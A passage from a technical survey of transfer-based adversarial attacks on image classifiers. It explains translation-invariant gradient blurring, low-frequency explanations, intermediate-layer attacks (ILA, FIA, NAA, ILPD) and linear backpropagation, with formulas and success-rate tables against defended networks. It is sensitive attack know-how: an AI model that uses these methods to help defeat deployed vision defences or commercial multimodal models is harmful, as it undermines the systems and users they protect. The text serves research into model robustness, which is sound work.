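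In the momentum version, the attacker blurs each gradient before adding it to the running total. TI-DIM, the strongest combination in the study, applies the same blur to DIM. The blur adds one convolution per step. *Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) extends the idea to rotation and scaling by defining the kernel in polar coordinates.

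For example, suppose the gradient across a row of five pixels is (4, −1, 3, −2, −2), the kernel is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and values beyond the ends count as zero. The second value becomes 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 1.25. The same calculation for every pixel gives (1.75, 1.25, 0.75, −0.75, −1.5). The second value is no longer negative, so the attacker now raises the first three pixels and lowers the last two.

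This step is slightly worse against the surrogate. By a linear estimate, moving every pixel one unit along the original signs raises the loss by 4 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12, while moving along the blurred signs raises it by only 4 − 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. The attacker accepts the smaller increase in the hope that the lone −1 was specific to the surrogate.

### Is the shortcut justified?

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that convolutional networks are not truly translation-invariant and assume only that the property nearly holds for small shifts. To check this, they shifted 1,000 images by −10 to 10 pixels in each dimension and, for each of four ordinary networks, averaged the loss at each of the 441 positions. The loss surfaces were generally smooth, which they took as support for the assumption.

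However, the test measured losses, while the shortcut depends on gradients. A function can have nearly the same value at two points but very different slopes. Averaging over 1,000 images can also hide large changes in loss for individual images.

The exact formula would produce no blur if the surrogate were perfectly translation-invariant, giving an image and all its shifted copies the same loss. The gradient would then move with the image. If the five pixels in the example moved one place to the right, the pattern 4, −1, 3, −2, −2 would move with them. The formula shifts each gradient back before averaging, so it would recover the same pattern every time, and the average would be the original gradient. Blurring requires the gradient to stay in place while the image moves, which would not happen in a translation-invariant network, so smooth loss surfaces do little to justify the kernel.

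Real networks are not perfectly translation-invariant, so when an image shifts, the gradient may not shift with it exactly. *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (2019) argues that standard convolutional networks with sub-sampling are sensitive to shifts. Their learned filters are small and not necessarily smooth, so a filter's response can change sharply from one position to the next. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well the kernel approximates real shifts.

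*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) offers some evidence that blurring the gradient with the kernel is a poor substitute for shifting the image, at least when the surrogate is adversarially trained. With such surrogates, the blur lowered transfer success from 67.6% to 49.2%, which Jiang and Chen attribute to over-smoothing. Real random shifts did not have the same effect.

### Choosing the kernel

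Dong and colleagues compared three sets of weights. A uniform kernel weights all shifts equally, a linear kernel reduces the weight steadily as the shift grows, and a Gaussian kernel follows a bell curve. They set the Gaussian's standard deviation to σ = k/√3 and describe the kernel's radius as 3σ, but that formula gives a radius of only about 1.7σ.

They made images on Inception-v3 with ε = 16, using ten steps for the iterative attacks, and tested them on eight defended victims. The average success rates were:

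| Attack | No kernel | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8% | 23.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 26.8% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| DIM | 19.7% | 29.8% | 40.0% | 41.1% |

Each of the three kernels helps a great deal. The uniform kernel does worst, which fits the researchers' view that larger shifts deserve less weight because the victim model will receive the unshifted image. They used the Gaussian kernel in the rest of the study, although it beats the linear one only for DIM.

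Success against the defences rose with the width of the Gaussian kernel until about 15 by 15 pixels and then levelled off. However, Zou and colleagues cite a finding by Lin and colleagues that smaller kernels work better when the attacker uses several surrogates.

A wide kernel also makes the perturbation smoother and easier to see. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes TI as widely used but notes that a fixed kernel leaves the same texture everywhere, which stands out more in some parts of an image than in others. Its attack instead varies the kernel with the local image gradient.

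For undefended victims, Dong and colleagues reduced the kernel to 7 by 7 pixels, reasoning that ordinary networks already rely on similar regions. The benefit depended heavily on the victim. Adding TI to DIM raised success against VGG-16 by 11 to 12 points and against the original version of ResNet-152 by 8 to 10 points, whichever surrogate they used. In the other twelve pairs of different surrogate and victim networks, the change ranged from −3.9 to +2.8 points and averaged about zero.

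One possible reason for the split is image size. VGG-16 and the original ResNet-152 normally take 224-pixel images, and shrinking a 299-pixel image to that size removes fine detail. A smoother perturbation would lose less of its strength.

### Results against eight defences

The eight defended victims include three adversarially trained networks, the top three defences from the NIPS 2017 contest, and two methods that clean the image before classification. In the strongest test, Dong and colleagues made the images on four ordinary networks at once, by fusing their logits:

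| Defence | How it works | DIM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ens3) | Trains on adversarial examples from an ensemble of three networks | 66.0% | 84.8% |
| Inception-v3 (ens4) | Does the same with four networks | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (ens) | Applies ensemble adversarial training to a larger network | 45.9% | 78.0% |
| Guided denoiser (1st in contest) | Removes the perturbation with a network trained to restore the classifier's normal output | 57.7% | 82.6% |
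| Random resizing and padding (2nd) | Resizes and pads the image at random before classification | 51.7% | 81.4% |
| Third-place entry | Shears, shifts, zooms and rotates the image | 63.7% | 83.1% |
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail by compressing the image | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Total variance minimisation | Rebuilds the image as a smoother version of itself | 64.1% | 79.8% |

The average success rate rose from 61.9% for DIM to 82.0% for TI-DIM, although none of the surrogates had any defence. Adding TI to MI-FGSM raised the average from 45.6% to 72.8%. With one surrogate, the success rates were lower but the gains were similar. For images made on Inception-ResNet-v2, the average rose from 37.3% with DIM to 60.6% with TI-DIM.

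These eight defences are not independent tests, because four rows of the table depend at least partly on one network, the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that each of the leading contest entries put some form of preprocessing in front of a set of classifiers that included this network. An attack that defeats it is therefore more likely to defeat the other three defences.

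The gain also depends on how the attacker measures the size of the perturbation. Dong and colleagues repeated the test, limiting the perturbation's root-mean-square size to 10 pixel values instead of limiting its largest entry. TI-DIM still outperformed DIM, by 62.4% to 49.9%, but adding TI to one-step FGSM raised the average by less than a point, compared with about 15 points in the main test.

Zou and colleagues later raised the success rates by combining TI with their multi-size version of DI and replacing the small steps with steps of the full size ε, clipping the result each time. Their best attack fooled six of these eight defences 93% of the time on average. TI has had more mixed results against vision transformers and newer defences.

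### Low frequencies as a rival explanation

In terms of frequency, blurring weakens fine grain (high frequencies) much more than gradual variations across the image (low frequencies). Under the 15-pixel Gaussian kernel, stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep about 86% of their strength, while stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep about 3%. Taking the sign afterwards brings back some sharp edges, but the perturbation still consists of larger patches than usual. Perhaps the attack fools defended models because of these coarse patches, and the argument about shifts is incidental.

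There is some reason to doubt the original explanation. A 15-pixel kernel represents shifts of at most 7 pixels, about 2% of the image's width, while each cell in an Inception-v3 network's 8-by-8 heatmap is about 37 pixels wide. Shifts that small can hardly make a perturbation independent of the regions a network relies on.

The blur was also successful before anyone connected it with translation. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe how they won both attack tracks of a successor to the NIPS contest. For targeted attacks they smoothed the gradient with a Gaussian filter, hoping to make the perturbation generalise better. With ten steps and a budget of 32, they tried to make victims give a chosen label:

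| Targeted attack | NASNet (undefended) | Guided denoiser | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| MI-FGSM with smoothing | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| MI-FGSM with both | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The two defences partly relied on networks that were also surrogates, so those columns overstate black-box success. NASNet was not a surrogate. The winners called the effectiveness of smoothing "not well-understood" and recommended further study.

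Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested whether low-frequency perturbations do well because low frequencies matter or simply because a smaller search space leaves less room for overfitting. They split the perturbation into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform and let MI-FGSM use only some of them. One version kept the lowest frequencies, one the highest, one a middle band and one a random selection. All four kept the same number of components, about 18% of the total in one typical setting.

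All four versions had a smaller search space, but only the low-frequency one improved, so a smaller search space isn't enough. The low-frequency version transferred much better than the unrestricted attack to the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, and to the same network behind the preprocessing of the top four NIPS defences. It didn't improve transfer from ordinary surrogates to NASNet. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter produced the same pattern, and neither method relies on shifted images.

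This closely matches TI's record of large gains against defended networks and almost none between most ordinary ones. It shows that removing high frequencies is enough to produce a gain like TI's. It does not rule out that shifts also help, because neither study compared the blur with an attack on real shifted copies. Jiang and Chen's comparison comes closest, but it covers only adversarially trained surrogates, which TI attacks don't usually use.

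### Which defences miss low frequencies?

The simplest version of the frequency explanation is that coarse perturbations survive denoising and compression. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) suggested this because denoising methods mostly leave low frequencies unchanged. Consistent with this, when Sharma, Ding and Brubaker attacked the adversarially trained network with low-frequency perturbations, adding the guided denoiser in front of it gave no protection.

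Against JPEG compression, TI-DIM beat DIM by only 0.9 points in the four-surrogate test, and JPEG also showed the smallest gain with each surrogate used alone. This is unexpected because JPEG discards fine detail, so TI should have helped against it more than against most defences. The largest gain in the table, 32 points, came against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which has no denoising or compression step for a perturbation to survive.

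A better explanation is that adversarial training did not protect the models against low-frequency perturbations. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker found that defended models were roughly as vulnerable to these perturbations as undefended ones. They suggest that adversarial training may rarely have produced such perturbations, so the networks never learned to resist them, but they leave open whether low-frequency perturbations are also inherently harder to defend against.

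The gap does not appear in every adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, the same researchers found that restricting the attack to low frequencies made it steadily weaker against an adversarially trained network. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion* (2025) starts from the opposite premise, that adversarially trained models are more robust at low frequencies, so attackers should emphasise high ones. The networks in TI's original tests came from an early form of adversarial training, so later models may not share their weakness.

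The effect of the blur also depends on where the attacker applies it. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) smooths the output of a network that generates adversarial images. Against adversarially trained models, a kernel of size 3 worked best, and larger ones weakened the attack. TI blurs the gradient before taking its sign, so the blur can change the direction in which a pixel moves but not the size of the step. This may be why TI tolerates a kernel five times as wide.

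Recent attacks only partly support the frequency explanation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports strong transfer from perturbations concentrated at low frequencies, but the attack also differs from competing methods in other ways. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested their attack with and without a filter that removes high frequencies directly from the gradient. The filter raised success by 4 to 6 points on two commercial models that take both images and text, and lowered it by about 2 points on a third.

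Another possible explanation is noise reduction. Jiang and Chen propose that DI helps when the surrogate's gradient is noisy and hurts when it is already smooth, as it tends to be in adversarially trained networks. The same reasoning would explain why TI's kernel helps attacks built on ordinary surrogates but hurts those built on adversarially trained ones. However, they present this only as a possible mechanism for DI, and nobody has yet established it for TI. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) also consider it unsettled whether and how attacks should favour particular frequencies.

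## Pushing on a hidden layer: the intermediate-level attack

The intermediate-level attack (ILA) takes an existing adversarial example and enlarges the change it causes at one hidden layer of the surrogate. Input-diversity and translation-invariant attacks instead aim to raise the loss at the surrogate's output, and differ from earlier attacks in how they compute the gradient.

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, had two reasons to expect better transfer. First, an ordinary adversarial perturbation transfers far better than random noise, so its direction is probably a fair guide to what fools other networks, even if it is not the best one. Second, larger perturbations tend to do more damage, and the budget ε limits only the size of the pixel changes. Two equally faint perturbations can change a hidden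 layer by very different amounts, so the attacker has room to enlarge the hidden change without making the perturbation more visible.

### Earlier attacks on hidden features

In 2018, Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, had already improved transfer by pushing an image's hidden features away from their original values. Their attack, TAP, adds two terms to the usual loss:

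$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; J(x^{adv}, y) + \lambda \sum_{d} \|T(F_d(x)) - T(F_d(x^{adv}))\|_2 + \eta \sum_i |R_i(x^{adv} - x)|$$

F_d(x) is the output of layer d, and the first sum usually runs over all layers. T takes the square root of each value's magnitude and keeps its sign, so that a few large activations do not dominate. R averages the perturbation over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels. Rewarding a large average favours perturbations in which neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, much as TI's blur does.

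Zhou and colleagues generated adversarial images on Inception-v3 with ε = 16 and measured how accurately other networks classified them. In these experiments and those of Huang and colleagues below, lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Inception-v4's accuracy was 22.1% under TAP, compared with 67.7% under I-FGSM and 47.3% under MI-FGSM. TAP's larger perturbations cannot explain its whole gain over I-FGSM. Its final step changes every pixel by the full budget, which I-FGSM does not do, but FGSM also uses the full budget, and Inception-v4's accuracy under FGSM was 70.2%.

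Zhou and colleagues argued that in a deep network the gradient of the output loss is tiny by the time it reaches the pixels, and that the feature distances supply a stronger one. They found that the feature distances helped little when the surrogate was VGG-16, a shallower network with much larger gradients, which fits this account. But the attack keeps only the gradient's sign, so a uniformly small gradient moves the pixels as far as a large one. The feature distances probably help by changing the gradient's direction.

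Maximising the distance between features, however, can change them without making the true label less likely. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) introduces a targeted "activation attack", in which the attacker picks a photograph of the target class and moves the image's activations at one layer towards that photograph's. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.07, images made on DenseNet-121 caused ResNet-50 to predict the target class 32.6 percentage points more often than with a targeted version of MI-FGSM. Success depended heavily on the layer, but the pattern across layers was similar for different victim networks, so an attacker might be able to choose a good layer without access to the victim.

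### The two stages of ILA

ILA takes its direction from an earlier attack. In the first stage, the attacker runs any attack on the surrogate, such as ten steps of I-FGSM, and obtains an adversarial example x′. The change that x′ causes at layer l becomes the guide:

$$\Delta y'_l = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$$

In the second stage, the attacker goes back to the clean image and searches for a different altered image x″ within the same pixel budget. Its change at the layer is Δy″ = F_l(x″) − F_l(x), and the goal is to make the projection of this change onto the guide as long as possible. The guide's length is constant during the search, so this amounts to maximising a dot product. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective is the *projection loss*, and Huang and colleagues call this version ILAP:

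$$L_{ILAP} = -\Delta y''_l \cdot \Delta y'_l$$

At each step the attacker runs x″ through the surrogate as far as layer l, computes the dot product, backpropagates it to the pixels, takes a signed step and clips the result. The second stage does not use the true label or the layers after l, so these affect the adversarial example only through the guide.

Suppose a layer has two features and the guide is (3, 1). A perturbation that changes the features by (6, 1) scores 3 × 6 + 1 × 1 = 19. One that changes them by (1, 8) produces a longer change, 8.1 compared with 6.1, but scores only 3 × 1 + 1 × 8 = 11. The guide itself scores 10. The attacker therefore prefers (6, 1), which is nearly twice as long as the guide and about 9 degrees away from it.

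### The flexible loss

A dot product multiplies length by alignment, so the attacker cannot adjust their relative importance. Huang and colleagues' *flexible loss*, ILAF, adds them instead:

$$L_{ILAF} = -\alpha \, r - \cos\theta, \qquad r = \frac{\|\Delta y''_l\|_2}{\|\Delta y'_l\|_2}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\Delta y'_l \cdot \Delta y''_l}{\|\Delta y'_l\|_2 \, \|\Delta y''_l\|_2}$$

The ratio r is the length of the change divided by the length of the guide. The angle between them is θ, and its cosine is 1 when they point the same way. With α = 0.5, the change (6, 1) from the example still scores higher than (1, 8), at 1.95 to 1.71. With α = 3, length counts for more, and (1, 8) scores higher, at 8.08 to 6.76.

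The 2019 paper writes the cosine with ‖Δy″‖ under both vectors, where one of them should have ‖Δy′‖. This must be a misprint, because doubling a perfectly aligned change would then halve a term that should depend only on direction. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, gives the correct formula in its appendix, equivalent to the one above. It also starts the search from x′ instead of the clean image. With the flexible loss, the search can't start from the clean image, because the change would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

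In tests with ResNet18 as the surrogate, the best flexible loss lowered the victims' accuracy by only about one percentage point more than the best projection loss. The best α varied by model and took substantial tuning, so the projection loss is the more practical choice.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Huang and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of about 95% and attacked them with ε = 0.015, or about 4 pixel values. To keep the comparison fair, they set 20 steps of I-FGSM or MI-FGSM against 10 steps of the same attack followed by 10 of ILAP. They also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The table gives each network's accuracy without and with ILAP, using ResNet18 as the surrogate:

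| First attack | ResNet18 (surrogate) | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 3.3% → 7.6% | 44.4% → 27.5% | 45.8% → 27.7% | 58.6% → 35.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 5.7% → 11.3% | 33.8% → 30.6% | 35.1% → 30.4% | 45.1% → 37.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.3% → 5.2% | 85.4% → 41.7% | 84.4% → 41.7% | 90.6% → 57.3% |
| DeepFool | 48.7% → 12.9% | 87.4% → 43.7% | 89.1% → 43.8% | 89.3% → 50.7% |

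ILAP improved transfer in every case. The largest gains came with Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, but both look for small perturbations and leave much of the budget unused, so some of those gains may come simply from a larger perturbation.

Without ILAP, MI-FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM, but I-FGSM gave better results after ILAP was applied. The perturbation that transfers better is therefore not necessarily the better guide for ILAP. ILAP also made the images from both attacks somewhat less effective against the surrogate.

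Huang and colleagues tested ILAP on 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 0.06. Adding ILAP to DI lowered the accuracy of Inception-v4 from 50.2% to 26.7%, and that of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 54.6% to 29.3%. Their re-implementation of TAP was stronger on its own than DI with ILAP, lowering Inception-v4's accuracy to 21.5%, and adding ILAP lowered it further to 16.3%. The ImageNet results may slightly overstate ILAP's effect, because they are labeled "Opt ILAP", the paper's term for tests in which the researchers picked the layer by checking results on the victim models.

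A competing group, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), later confirmed that the gains are large in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*. They made adversarial ImageNet images on ResNet-50 and tested them on ten other networks. ILA raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 48.4% to 87.5% when each pixel value could change by up to 16, and from 11.7% to 27.3% when the limit was 4. Because ILA accepts any first attack, it can also refine images made with linear backpropagation, the subject of the next section.

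### Choosing the layer without a victim

Whether ILA is worth using can depend on which layer it targets. In the 2018 tests, which used the flexible loss and ResNet18 as the surrogate, I-FGSM alone reduced SENet18's accuracy to 44.4%. ILA reduced it further to 27.4% when it targeted the third of ResNet18's four residual stages, but only to 42.4% when it targeted the fourth. Targeting ResNet18's first layer gave 34.7%.

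An attacker who can't test images on the victim needs another way to find the right layer. Huang and colleagues' method uses only the surrogate. The attacker runs ILAP once for each candidate layer and then measures the "disturbance" at every layer of the surrogate, meaning the length of the new change divided by the length of the first attack's change:

$$f(l) = \frac{\|\Delta y''_l\|_2}{\|\Delta y'_l\|_2}$$

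Each run gives a curve across the layers, which usually peaks at the layer the attacker targeted because ILAP has enlarged the change most there. Runs aimed at the last few layers may show no peak. Huang and colleagues recommend targeting the latest layer that still produces a peak.

For ResNet18 this rule selects the third residual stage, which was also the best choice against every victim for all four first attacks in the table. For GoogLeNet it selects layer 9, although layer 3 worked better with I-FGSM, by at most 1.3 points. The researchers found the rule by examining the same four networks they tested it on, so these results alone do not show how well it works elsewhere.

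### Why a middle layer works best

Huang and colleagues explain the advantage of a middle layer with an ideal they call the *best transfer direction*. Take a large set M of different networks and find the altered image x*, within the budget, that changes the labels of as many of them as possible:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \sum_{m \in M} \mathbb{1}[m(x') \ne m(x)]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 for each network whose label changes and 0 for the others. The best transfer direction is x* − x divided by its length. In their experiments, the researchers approximated it with a perturbation designed to fool all four CIFAR-10 networks at once. They then identified three factors that change with depth.

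One factor is the quality of the guide at each layer. The researchers compared the hidden changes caused by I-FGSM with those caused by the four-network perturbation, and the angle between them was smaller at deeper layers of ResNet18. This suggests that I-FGSM is a poor guide at early layers and a better one later. To test this, they used the four-network perturbation as the guide instead, and ILAP improved substantially at early layers and hardly at all at late ones, as this account predicts. The size of the improvement is weaker evidence, because the researchers had made the new guide partly on the victim networks.

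Another factor is how well a linear function approximates the rest of the network. ILAP scores a hidden change with a weighted sum, whereas the surrogate passes it through further layers and ReLUs. Fewer of these remain after a later target layer, so the approximation is more accurate.

Near the output, though, this accuracy becomes a drawback. The surrogate's boundary between labels is exactly linear at the final layer, but transfer depends on a boundary that many networks would share, which is probably less linear in one surrogate's features. Huang and colleagues suggest that ILAP does badly near the output because its linear approximation fits the surrogate's boundary better than the shared one.

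To test this, they built two versions of ResNet18 with three extra linear layers before the last one, and in one version they put a nonlinear activation after each extra layer. ILAP's performance fell less sharply towards the end of that version, though it was worse at earlier layers. Both results fit the account, but they come from modifying a single network.

The 2018 version explained the last-peak rule differently. Huang and colleagues supposed that networks share their low-level features and begin to differ at some depth, so the attacker should target the latest layer that is still shared. They also argued that later layers dampen a hidden change, so the attacker should make it as late as possible. Both accounts fit the rule, so the rule is better supported than either of them.

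The same version reports an experiment on shared features. The researchers attacked each of 256 channels in one ResNet18 layer separately and tested the images on GoogLeNet. Attacks on channels whose activations varied more across the dataset transferred better. The researchers concluded that such channels carry information that different networks share. These channels may also simply be easier to change by a large amount.

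### Guides from every step of an attack

ILA uses only the end point of the first attack, which may already have overfitted to the surrogate. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, by running I-FGSM for different numbers of steps before applying ILA. Transfer was best after about ten steps and declined steadily with more, even though the extra steps helped I-FGSM on its own.

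Their own method uses the whole course of the first attack. At each step t, the attacker records the features h_t at the chosen layer and the loss l_t. A linear regression then finds weights w that predict the loss from the change in the features:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{t=0}^{p} \left( w \cdot (h_t - h_0) - l_t \right)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

In the second stage, the attacker maximises w · Δy″, so w replaces ILA's guide. If λ is very large, w points in the same direction as the sum of the recorded changes, each multiplied by its loss. Li, Guo and Chen used this shortcut in their main tests because it avoids inverting a matrix and reduces accuracy very little.

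In the two-feature example, suppose the first attack changed the features by (2, 2) after one step, with a loss of 1, and by (3, 1) after the next, with a loss of 2. The weights are then 1 × (2, 2) + 2 × (3, 1) = (8, 4). This gives the second feature half the weight of the first, compared with a third under ILA's guide of (3, 1). The full method also scales the recorded changes to equal length before combining them. With only one recorded change, it reduces to ILA.

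On ImageNet with ε = 0.03, adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ten other networks on average 25.3% of the time with I-FGSM, 56.5% with ILA and 60.4% with the regression method. At ε = 0.1, ILA reached 94.9%, and the regression method added only 0.2 points. ILA and the regression method took practically the same time to run. MI-FGSM again did better than I-FGSM on its own (34.9% against 25.3%) but worse as the first attack for ILA (54.4% against 56.5%).

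In the 2022 extension, often called ILA++, Guo and colleagues tried other kinds of regression. Support vector regression did as well as the original ridge regression, averaging 88.7% to ridge regression's 88.6% at a budget of 16 pixel values. They also tested a normalised version of the attack to see how much the length of the hidden change matters. Ridge regression's average fell to 31.5%, well below plain I-FGSM, which shows that a good direction at the hidden layer is of little use unless the change is also large.

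### Weighting features by their importance

Two later attacks calculate the weights directly, without running another attack first. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) criticised attacks that distort every feature indiscriminately, such as NRDM, which maximises the distance between the original and altered features at one layer. Some of those features respond to noise that only the surrogate has learned to use, so distorting them wastes effort and overfits the attack to the surrogate.

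Their feature importance-aware attack (FIA) judges each feature by its gradient, meaning how fast the true label's logit would rise if that feature grew stronger. A single gradient map looks noisy, so the attacker masks random pixels of the clean image, computes the gradient for many such copies and averages the results. Features that respond to the object should keep their importance under different masks, while those specific to the surrogate should average out. The attacker then minimises the weighted sum

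$$\sum_j \bar{\Delta}_j \, F_{l,j}(x^{adv})$$

where Δ̄_j is the average gradient for feature j. This weakens features that support the true label and strengthens those that count against it.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA fooled Inception-v4 83.5% of the time, compared with 60.3% for NRDM and 64.6% for DIM. FIA's lead over DIM depends on the networks. It was smaller with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, where FIA reached 85.3% and DIM 80.3%.

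*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that gradients at the original image can understate a feature's importance. When a network is already confident, strengthening an important feature further may barely change the output, so the gradient is close to zero. This is called saturation.

Their neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) instead measures how much each feature contributes as the image brightens from black to its full intensity. An exact calculation would need nearly a million gradients per step, because each feature has its own gradient with respect to the pixels. Zhang and colleagues assumed that, along this path, changes in the early part of the network are uncorrelated with changes in the gradient of the later part. The contribution of feature j then becomes approximately

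$$A_j \approx (y_j - y'_j) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\big(y(x_m)\big)$$

where F is the network's output, y_j and y′_j are the feature's values for the image and for a black image, and x_m is the image at m/n of its intensity. This takes only n gradients in all. The attacker minimises the total contribution, optionally giving positive and negative contributions different weights.

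NAA improved only slightly on FIA against undefended networks, but much more against adversarially trained ones. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rate rose from 83.2% to 85.0% against Inception-v4, and from 20.0% to 31.5% against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2.

In their basic forms, these attacks have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Each gives every feature at one layer a constant weight and looks for a perturbation whose hidden change has the highest weighted sum. They differ in where the weights come from:

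| Attack | Source of the weights |
|---|---|
| ILA | The hidden change caused by a finished adversarial example |
| ILA++ | A regression that predicts the loss from the hidden changes during an attack |
| FIA | The true label's gradient, averaged over masked copies, with its sign reversed |
| NAA | The output's gradient, averaged over darker copies, with its sign reversed |

The objection to indiscriminate distortion therefore applies less to ILA than to NRDM, because ILA's guide already separates features to strengthen from features to weaken. Neither Wang, Guo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included ILA in their main comparisons. In a later test on ImageNet, the average success rates of the two approaches were almost equal, at 47.0% for ILA++ and 46.4% for NAA.

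The Pixel2Feature attack (P2FA), one of the newer attacks in this family, perturbs the features themselves several times according to their importance and then converts the result back into pixels. Wang and colleagues list it in their 2026 benchmark.

### Merging the two stages: perturbation decay

ILA's second stage rewards the change for its length along the guide but does not require it to point in the same direction. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured a cosine of about 0.90 between ILA's final change and its guide on CIFAR-10, an angle of roughly 26 degrees.

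That drift weakened the attack. Among changes to the hidden layer's output with similar projections onto the guide, those further from its direction caused a lower loss on the victim. Some shorter changes that followed the guide exactly did more damage than ILA's longer one. To simplify the analysis, the researchers used a surrogate and victim with identical early layers, so the effect may differ between unrelated networks.

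Simply stretching the guide would not solve the problem, because there may be no image within the budget that produces the stretched change. Li and colleagues' solution, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), looks for direction and length at the same time. They split the surrogate into an early part h and a later part g, and shrink the hidden change before it enters g:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; J\Big(g\big(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}(h(x + \delta) - h(x))\big), \, y\Big)$$

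Here J is the loss computed from g's output, and γ is usually between 2 and 10. With γ = 2, if a perturbation δ changes the two features by (6, 2), the later layers receive a change of only (3, 1). The attacker has to find a perturbation that raises the loss even when the feature change is halved. The finished image produces the full change, which has the same direction and twice the length. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary attack.

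Li and colleagues also offer an explanation based on gradients. In their tests, the surrogate's and victim's gradients grew less alike after the first few steps of I-FGSM. ILPD computes the later layers' gradient at features closer to those of the clean image, where the two networks' predictions probably differ less. They argue that ILA does something similar, because its guide approximates the gradient at the clean features. That derivation is loose because it assumes the first attack moved the features along that gradient.

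For the main ImageNet test, they made images on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 pixel values and attacked 13 other networks, including four vision transformers:

| Attack | Average success | ResNet-152 | ViT-B (transformer) | Swin-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.4% | 18.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| DI | 46.9% | 47.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| NAA | 46.4% | 58.8% | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| ILA++ | 47.0% | 55.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
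| ILPD | 57.1% | 69.9% | 20.4% | 26.9% |

ILPD led by ten points on average, and combining it with DI raised its average to 63.2%. The researchers added random noise to the clean image at each ILPD step to match the random transformations in ILA++ and NAA, so the figures do not isolate the effect of decay. DI, which needs no access to hidden layers, matched ILA++ and NAA on average, although both did better than DI against ResNet-152.

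ILPD also made the choice of layer less important. Splitting ResNet-50 at any of the first eleven positions gave an average success rate above 53%, higher than any competing method in the table. Its gains over I-FGSM against defended networks were uneven. The success rate rose from 10.9% to 50.0% against an adversarially robust EfficientNet, but only from 9.1% to 11.4% against a robust ResNet-50.

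## Changing the backward pass: linear backpropagation and the skip gradient method

Linear backpropagation (LinBP) and the skip gradient method (SGM) keep the ordinary loss but change how the attacker computes its gradient, whereas attacks on hidden layers change what the attacker tries to maximise.

LinBP grew out of an early hypothesis by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that adversarial examples transfer because modern networks are nearly linear. Two linear classifiers trained on the same data tend to learn similar weights, so a perturbation that follows the weights of one should also raise the loss of the other. If deep networks behave much like linear models, their adversarial examples should transfer for the same reason.

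Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that there was little evidence from large networks that linearity makes adversarial examples transfer. They tested the idea by making a surrogate more linear and checking whether its adversarial examples transferred better.

### Removing ReLUs from the surrogate

Guo and colleagues used a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10 as the surrogate. They removed all the ReLUs from its last two blocks to make that part of the network linear, then attacked three other networks with ε = 0.03, or about 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. With no further training, this change raised the average success rate of I-FGSM from 63.7% to 76.4%, but lowered that of one-step FGSM from 40.6% to 29.0%.

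Removing the ReLUs also made the surrogate less accurate, so the researchers fine-tuned it. I-FGSM's success rate rose to 91.5% after about 80 passes through the training data and then declined, which they attributed to overfitting. Even after the decline, the altered network remained a better surrogate than the original. A network trained from scratch without those ReLUs ended up at a similar level.

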